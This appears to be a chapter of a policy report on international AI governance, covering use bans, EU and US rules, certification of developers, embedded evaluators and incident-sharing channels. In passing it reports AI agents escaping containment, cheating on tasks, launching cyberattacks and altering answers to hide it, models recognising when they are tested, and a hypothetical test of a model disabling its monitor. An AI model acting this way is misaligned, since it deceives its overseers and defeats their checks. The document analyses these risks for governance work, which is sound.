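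To gather evidence against a developer, testers could try to get dangerous help from the model and record how often they succeed. But they can't safely build the pathogen to see whether the instructions work, and they can't publish their proof without spreading the instructions. Evidence against a user is hard to get because harmless questions far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives ten million questions about biology a week, 100 of them from people who want a weapon. A filter that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 10,000 flags, fewer than 1% of them correct, and still miss five dangerous requests. A flag therefore only justifies further investigation, for instance of the account's history or the user's purchases. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous requests but would also block more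 legitimate ones, such as those from vaccine researchers.

Exceptions would have to cover medicine, defensive research and safety testing. The European Union has comparable exceptions for medical uses and for testers who check whether a system complies. A developer could block the most sensitive biology questions by default and answer them only for laboratories whose identity and purpose it has checked. Governments would want the same access for research into defending against biological attack. Anyone running a secret weapons programme would describe it as defensive research, so this exception is the most open to abuse.

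Penalties have to apply before any harm occurs, because no fine could make up for a pandemic. The EU law does this well, since a provider is in breach as soon as it releases a system without adequate safeguards, whether or not anyone has misused it. Under the EU template, a company with €50 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €3.5 billion, which might persuade it to invest in safeguards. A fine won't deter someone prepared to cause a pandemic. For individual users, the penalty would have to come from criminal law, and for a state, from whatever the treaty's members were willing to impose.

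With all five parts in place, the ban would be most effective against individuals and small groups who rely on models hosted on a company's servers. It would be less effective against people who use published weights, and least effective against states.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have produced one binding set of bans, a draft on autonomous weapons and two brief understandings between American and Chinese presidents.

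| | EU prohibited practices | Draft on autonomous weapons | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden act** | Ten practices, such as social scoring | Mainly, using weapons whose effects nobody can predict and limit | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | Leaving "major" military actions to AI |
| **Who is bound** | Providers and professional users in the EU | States that accept the final text | Two governments, politically | Two governments, politically |
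| **Evidence of a breach** | Complaints and investigations | Still open | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed |
| **Exceptions** | Military, defence and national security, plus narrower ones | Still open | None stated | Anything that isn't "major" |
| **Penalty** | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Still open | None | None |

The first bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025) lists the prohibited practices, which include scoring people on their social behaviour, collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, inferring employees' emotions and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The two bans on sexual images started to apply on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce them, and people can complain to these authorities or go directly to court, according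 to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

These bans have little bearing on existential risk. They cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not building it, and the preamble to the 2026 amendment states that the amendment should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability. The most relevant ban is the one on manipulation. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers deceptive techniques that have the "effect" of pushing people into seriously harmful decisions, even if nobody intended this. It could therefore apply to a product whose AI had begun to manipulate people in pursuit of its own goals.

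The Act does not apply to systems that organisations, public or private, use only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to a recital, the Act does apply if someone uses such a system for another purpose, such as policing. The exclusion matters for mass surveillance, which could count as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition if it made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. Security services are the most likely to build a system for mass surveillance, and the Act mostly does not cover them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against AI mass surveillance in 2021, but it is not legally binding.

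### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons including mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty's members instead gave a group of experts ten meeting days a year and told it to decide by consensus, which Stop Killer Robots criticized in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

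In these talks, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some such weapons use no AI, and that many military drones fall outside the definition because a person controls them remotely.

By August 2026 the experts had a draft. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it prohibits using autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. It also requires human judgement and control, and realistic testing. But it does not ban weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed a rule that would have limited attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC asked for both rules, partly so that the text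 would do more than repeat existing law. It illustrates the danger of omitting the second with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon may strike the bus after it has returned to civilian use.

The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of the 128 members can block a decision, so they settled on a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. That missed the 2026 target, although Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the result a "significant achievement". A month earlier,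 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. Supporters could therefore negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the powers that stayed out.

Even a strong treaty would reduce existential risk only indirectly. It might slow the build-up of armed machines that an uncontrolled AI system could take over, or make it less likely that automated forces escalate a crisis before leaders can react. But the draft is mainly about protecting civilians in individual attacks, and sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons a country may own.

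### The American and Chinese understandings

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, and that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The understanding addresses a plausible cause of catastrophe, although humanity might recover even from a nuclear war. It covers only the final decision, and an AI system that warns of incoming missiles may in practice determine that decision if the president has only a few minutes to respond.

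By the American account, Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports how the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in a television interview the next day. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, but the second probably would not.

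No written statement released after the meeting mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's official news agency gave a vaguer account than Bessent's, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026). Xi had made a similar remark in Washington in September. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it. Human involvement could become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

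The two understandings are the only items in the table that the United States and China have both accepted, and they are also the least specific of the four.

### Shared interests and low costs

Supporters of use bans argue that rivals can agree on them because both want to avoid the same disasters and neither gives up much. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called an agreement rational because each country wants the other to follow some rules (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In the earlier example of two racing states, restraint meant giving up the chance of a prize worth 100 for an outcome worth 60. But a state that doesn't want to build biological weapons gives up almost nothing by promising not to build them with AI. It can keep the promise even if it expects its rival to cheat, so it needs much less trust.

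Recent diplomacy partly supports this. Trump rejected global control of AI in September 2026 but still reached an understanding with Xi in November. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was possible. However, an agreement that requires neither side to give anything up may not change what either side does.

The great powers have resisted bans that would make them give up something they value. The talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade. In a dispute over a $200 million contract in early 2026, the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, so it evidently considered them a significant constraint. Anthropic refused, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department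 of War*, the company's chief executive stressed how much other military and intelligence work its models already did.

A ban that requires states to give up little can still be valuable if it binds someone other than those states. Every government, even one that distrusts all the others, has reason to fear a private group with a biological weapon. A shared rule would stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest safeguards. Amodei's proposal would do more than repeat the existing prohibition. He also asked for common standards for testing models and better ways to verify what they can do, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Those additions would be more demanding because they would require companies to open their models to outsiders, and the United States told the same meeting that it opposed a global regulatory body.

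### Dangerous systems that nobody misuses

The main objection to use bans is that they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Of the three conditions for loss of control described earlier, they can affect only the access people give a system, not its capabilities or goals. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that at a UN event in September 2026, Bengio called it "almost certain" that some AI systems will be able to get through our defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment.

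AI can cause this kind of harm without anyone misusing it. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide it. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic reported four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. A ban on using AI for cyberattacks would have made little difference, because nobody had asked for a cyberattack. The threat of a fine does not deter a model, though it may make a company more careful.

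Restricting access can still prevent some disasters. An AI system without access to nuclear command cannot launch missiles by itself, whatever its goals are. This protection is worth having against moderately capable systems, but it is weaker against much more capable ones. Bengio warns that an AI could persuade a person to act for it, and that person could be someone who controls the launch.

Bans on behaviours answer the objection more directly, because some would forbid the dangerous system itself. A ban on developing AI that can copy itself without permission, for example, applies before anyone uses it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for a limit of this kind, so the idea has some support on both sides. But enforcing it requires a test that can find the ability before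 release, and Transformer reports that such testing is becoming harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If the rule worked, a developer whose best model failed the test would have to stop work on it while competitors caught up. A behaviour ban strong enough to prevent loss of control would therefore meet much of the resistance that a limit on training meets.

The objection also assumes that loss of control is the most important danger. Someone more worried about an engineered pandemic has good reason to want the biological weapons ban even if it does nothing about superintelligence. Supporters may add that narrow agreements prepare the way for broader ones, which is plausible for biological weapons. To enforce the ban, governments would need common tests, secure access to unreleased models and officials with the power to delay a release, and they could later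 use these to check for loss of control. But the ban would not help them find hidden chips, and a politician who had signed it might feel less pressure to sign anything more demanding.

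## Safety standards and the certification of AI developers

A ban on releasing dangerous models only works if somebody can tell which models are dangerous. Other industries handle this through certification. One organisation writes a standard, an independent assessor tests a product or company against it, and a certificate records the result. Laws, customers or insurers give companies a reason to get certified. Some proposals call for certifying countries' regulation, but most focus on the companies that build frontier models.

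### From a standard to a consequence

SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect their customers' data, became almost compulsory without any law requiring it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) describe how large business customers began to demand the audit before buying from a supplier, and hope that AI certification could spread the same way.

Catastrophic risk is a harder case, because the customer bears so little of it. A bank has reason to care whether a supplier leaks its data, but much less reason to care whether a chatbot it uses would help a stranger make a virus. An insurer's loss is also limited, because a policy pays out only up to a fixed sum, however bad the accident. Insurers may also stop offering cover. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that American courts became so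 unpredictable in the 1980s that vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. For the worst risks, the consequences for developers probably have to come from law.

| Link in the chain | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreement on what counts as safe, and a way to measure it | It covers only paperwork, or describes last year's technology |
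| Assessor | Skill, access and independence | The developer controls its fees or what it may see |
| Certificate | A clear scope and an expiry date | The developer changes the model, and the certificate no longer describes it |
| Consequence | Something the developer would lose without the certificate | Customers do not care, or the government is unwilling to act |

Accreditation is a check on the assessors themselves, and it is only starting to appear for AI. In autumn 2026 California passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). More than 1,400 standards already concern AI, according to a dataset cited in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that companies do not know which standards to follow or which assessors to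 hire.

### Certifying a process, a model or a company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside body that it has an AI policy, makes particular people responsible for it, assesses the risks of its systems and audits itself. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a system may be. In principle, a developer could be certified with a model that helps people make weapons, provided it had followed its own procedure for assessing and accepting that risk. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance schemes and rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on outside assurance, but found that it requires no evidence about a system's effects on people.

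Critics therefore say such certificates reward paperwork. The same problem arose in medical devices, where the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German assessor certified its quality management. Defenders of process standards can reply that good procedures are still necessary, since a developer with no system for recording accidents will probably miss some. Papakonstantinou and colleagues treat ISO/IEC 42001 as a starting point for certification. That seems right, but it also means the certificate alone provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

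A certificate for a model would instead record how it did in specified tests. This is closer to what people want to know, but it goes out of date quickly because, as Ball notes, developers adjust their models almost weekly. He would rather regulate the company, including its research practices, its security and the models it uses only internally. Company-level certification is best suited to the risk of losing control of a model, because a model could cause trouble inside the company before anyone decides to release it. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, so models still need to be tested.

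Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on real-world results, including benefits, with higher tiers for stronger evidence. This could work well for AI used in hospitals or schools, where good and bad results accumulate quickly. It is much less useful for existential risk, because a model may have an excellent record until it causes a catastrophe, and benefits to patients do not make up for a higher chance of extinction.

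### A model on its way to a certificate

Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a new model, M, which it plans to offer through its own servers. The numbers in this example are invented.

The assessors begin with biological misuse. They recruit 200 people with no training in biology and ask them to plan a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Half can use M with its refusals switched off, and the other half have only a search engine. In the first group, 25 people succeed, compared with 10 in the second. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true difference could be from about 5 to 25.

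The standard now needs a limit. If the limit is 10 points, the test has not shown whether M is above or below it, and the result depends on who has the burden of proof, as in the conditional treaty. It is also unclear why the limit should be 10. To derive it from an acceptable number of deaths, the standard's writers would need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how well success at the harmless task predicts success in a real attack, and they know neither.

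They could avoid this by requiring only that M is not much more helpful than models already on the market. But if each new model can pass while being 10% more helpful than the last, the tenth new model could be 2.6 times as helpful as the original.

The assessors then switch the safeguards back on and spend 1,000 hours trying to get round them. After 600 hours, one of them finds a way of phrasing questions that defeats the filters. The developer fixes the problem, and the assessors find nothing else in the remaining 400 hours. That might be enough protection against a lone amateur but far too little against a state laboratory, so the standard has to specify what kind of attacker the safeguards must stop. The certificate also has to lapse if the developer publishes M's weights, since anyone could then remove the safeguards.

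To test for loss of control, the assessors put M in 3,000 simulated situations where it could disable the software that monitors it. It never tries. If M behaves the same way outside the tests, they can be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations. (If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But if M meets ten million such situations a week in real use, the result is compatible with 10,000 attempts a week. Monitoring that catches 99% of them would still miss 100 a week.

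Most of those attempts might be harmless, and nobody can say how many would be too many. Aviation regulators, by contrast, aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours, and engineers can show that they have met this target by combining the measured failure rates of independent parts. AI developers have no such rates, and their safeguards are often not independent. For example, if a copy of a model monitors that model, both may fail in the same situation.

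The calculation also assumes that M doesn't know it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports on an Anthropic model from September 2025 that showed such awareness in about 13% of cases, for instance by telling the tester. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, the model sometimes misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier models. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, but assessors can repeat Anthropic's experiment on M, look through records of how the developer's staff have used it, and check whether its training rewarded deception. These checks require much more access than a normal test.

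Without an agreed threshold, the developer can argue in writing that the risk is low, and the assessors can judge whether the argument is sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research in this way. Anthropic planned changes to the report after an initial review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took these changes into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

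METR found the argument inadequate but did not find the model dangerous. A certifier in the same position would have to either refuse a certificate to a model that may be safe or grant one that the evidence doesn't support. By the time the review came out in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to it immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

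Anthropic acted first, by giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or some details of how the models are built. METR can publish without permission, but Anthropic may remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified.

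METR is the only organisation with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months to work on the problem of models that recognise tests. The team will examine four claims about subversion: training did not reward it, determined testing doesn't bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A model that behaves well only in tests could satisfy the second claim and still fail the others. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's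 largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement is not what Altman promised, because each assessor gets only the access its assignment requires. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so access may grow.

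Outside access has produced findings that a company might not have published on its own. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But the teams are very small. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice to draw on, and that six people will struggle just to read everything. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

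### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, and regulators presume that a company following an official European standard is obeying the law. No such standard existed for these models, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it meets its duties.

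Under the code's safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines levels of risk, decides which it would accept, tests the model and reports to the EU's AI Office before release. Outside evaluators must normally take part, but a developer may go without them if it can't find qualified ones or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Nobody issues a certificate, but the Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the model off the market.

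This consequence is stronger than those in most certification schemes, but the developer sets the threshold. The AI Office can challenge the threshold, but like the assessors of model M, it would lack an agreed measure.

The EU's experience also supports the complaint that standards develop more slowly than the technology. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the main standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules that depended on them. One answer is to put broad goals in the law and the details in documents that are easier to revise, as the EU did with its code. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would likewise update their thresholds at regular intervals. Officials can then tighten the details quickly as the technology changes, but companies can also lobby them to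 loosen the details quickly.

### The American review and proposals to block releases

The US government tests frontier models before release, though no law requires companies to submit them. By May 2026, five leading developers had agreed to give early access to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what a model can do, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

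The executive order on early access, which followed in June, asked companies for their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware reported that the National Security Agency and two other agencies were to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualify. The White House finalised the testing framework in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking capabilities, which is very different from a test for loss of control. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government still had not published it. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a pass is meaningful.

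The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials assessed its capabilities. The government could therefore already hold models back, but the laws it relied on were written for other purposes and there were few published rules.

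In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page White House accord promising internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Crowell & Moring note that President Trump called this "self-policing". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are common standards to audit against.

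In June, Amodei had called for a stricter system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or private organisations inspected by the government could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release.

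Aviation certification has sometimes failed, which is partly why the comparison is useful. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed it. After a loss of control over AI, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Amodei accepts that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that stronger measures might then be necessary. His company, Anthropic, has been less ambitious in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

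*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company may release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

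Whether a model needs approval or the government must act to block it matters most when test results are inconclusive, as they were for model M. Under MONITOR, M could not go on sale without approval. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could release M unless the government showed that catastrophe was imminent, and the test results were far too weak to show that. SAFE is the only one of the three bills that would apply to a model before its developer starts using it, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. None of the bills has passed.

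### Private certifiers under a government licence

Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with frontier AI. He proposes that a government commission license several private certifiers, each with its own standards, and that developers choose among them. Joining would be voluntary. Each certifier would audit its developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this to how fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a telephone.

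Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Cautious companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that is lenient with reckless ones. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and a government might hesitate to do that. The commission would also probably act only after something had gone wrong.

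The scheme's main reward also has little to do with existential risk from loss of control, because the legal protection covers misuse by customers. A developer whose own model escapes from a test and does damage stays fully liable with or without a certificate, which is sensible. In biology, the protection could even weaken a developer's motive for caution, because victims of a certified model's misuse could not sue. As a possible compromise, Ball suggests ending full protection above a certain amount of damage or number of deaths.

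Any certifier that earns its fees from the companies it assesses has a reason to please them. Ball would consider requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on the staff. Another option is to change how certifiers are paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment in which some factories no longer chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Instead, auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. They reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A government could assign AI assessors in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers, although random assignment works less well when only a few organisations are competent to do the job.

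That shortage also limits how strict independence rules can be. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Public assessors can also face pressure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI and lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

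Certification might also protect large companies from competition, since they can most easily pay for it. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* makes this point about OpenAI, which has called for mandatory testing before release. Such a rule could keep cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. The usual reply is to exempt smaller firms. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026 applied its main duties only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with rich investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Amodei's compute threshold would cover that start-up, and the government could pay for testing if the cost threatened to keep the start-up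 out of the market.

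## Sharing information about risks and incidents

Regulators, certifiers and treaty inspectors need information about frontier models, but a handful of companies hold most of it. Sharing some of it is the mildest of the proposed tools, since nobody has to stop building or releasing anything. Scientific assessments take months to write, government institutes exchange test methods and results over weeks, and alerts about incidents may have to arrive within hours.

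### Scientific assessments

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. About 100 independent experts review the published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. They write for governments but recommend no policies. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

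The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and may consider only non-military AI. Each year, at a UN meeting on AI governance, they give governments a summary of the evidence, also without recommendations. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and it declined to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report after supporting the first.

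A government can use these assessments to decide how worried to be. States A and B, in the earlier example, could disagree about restraint only because they estimated the risk differently. Inspections could not settle that disagreement, but shared evidence might narrow it. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. That is probably too strong for vague agreements such as Biden and Xi's understanding on nuclear weapons, which required little of either side, but it is more plausible for a treaty that requires states to give up something valuable.

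A yearly expert report depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. It also contains little information about recent events, so it can't replace faster ways of sharing information.

### Test methods and results

In November 2024 the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed a network to compare how they test models. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

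The institutes exchange methods and findings and publish some of them, usually weeks or months after the work. An institute that receives a method can repeat the test or judge how far to trust another country's result. The conditional treaty would need this exchange, since its institutes would rely on each other's verdicts. But membership does not give an institute the power to delay a release in another country.

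China is outside the network. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivals can share testing methods more easily than results, because results reveal what a particular model can do. Sharing methods still carries some risk, because a good test of biological knowledge shows which steps in making a biological weapon are hard.

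### Incident alerts

Some developers already have to report incidents to a government. California's Senate Bill 53 gives them 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines suit regulators' investigations, but most are too long to help anyone stop an incident in progress.

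Companies and governments also alert their peers. In 2025, the largest American developers agreed to use an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026 and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found conspicuous gaps in how countries exchange risk information across borders and practise for emergencies.

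### The channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi Jinping's state visit. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that endanger national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). When the visit ended, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

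*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses the term AI and has "in November". The difference in name doesn't matter as long as both sides mean AI in general, but a channel limited to superintelligence would cover no current incidents, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

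Neither text defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would cover both accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Triolo's definition might lead to frequent alerts about break-ins that did no damage, while a channel based on Chan's might go unused for years.

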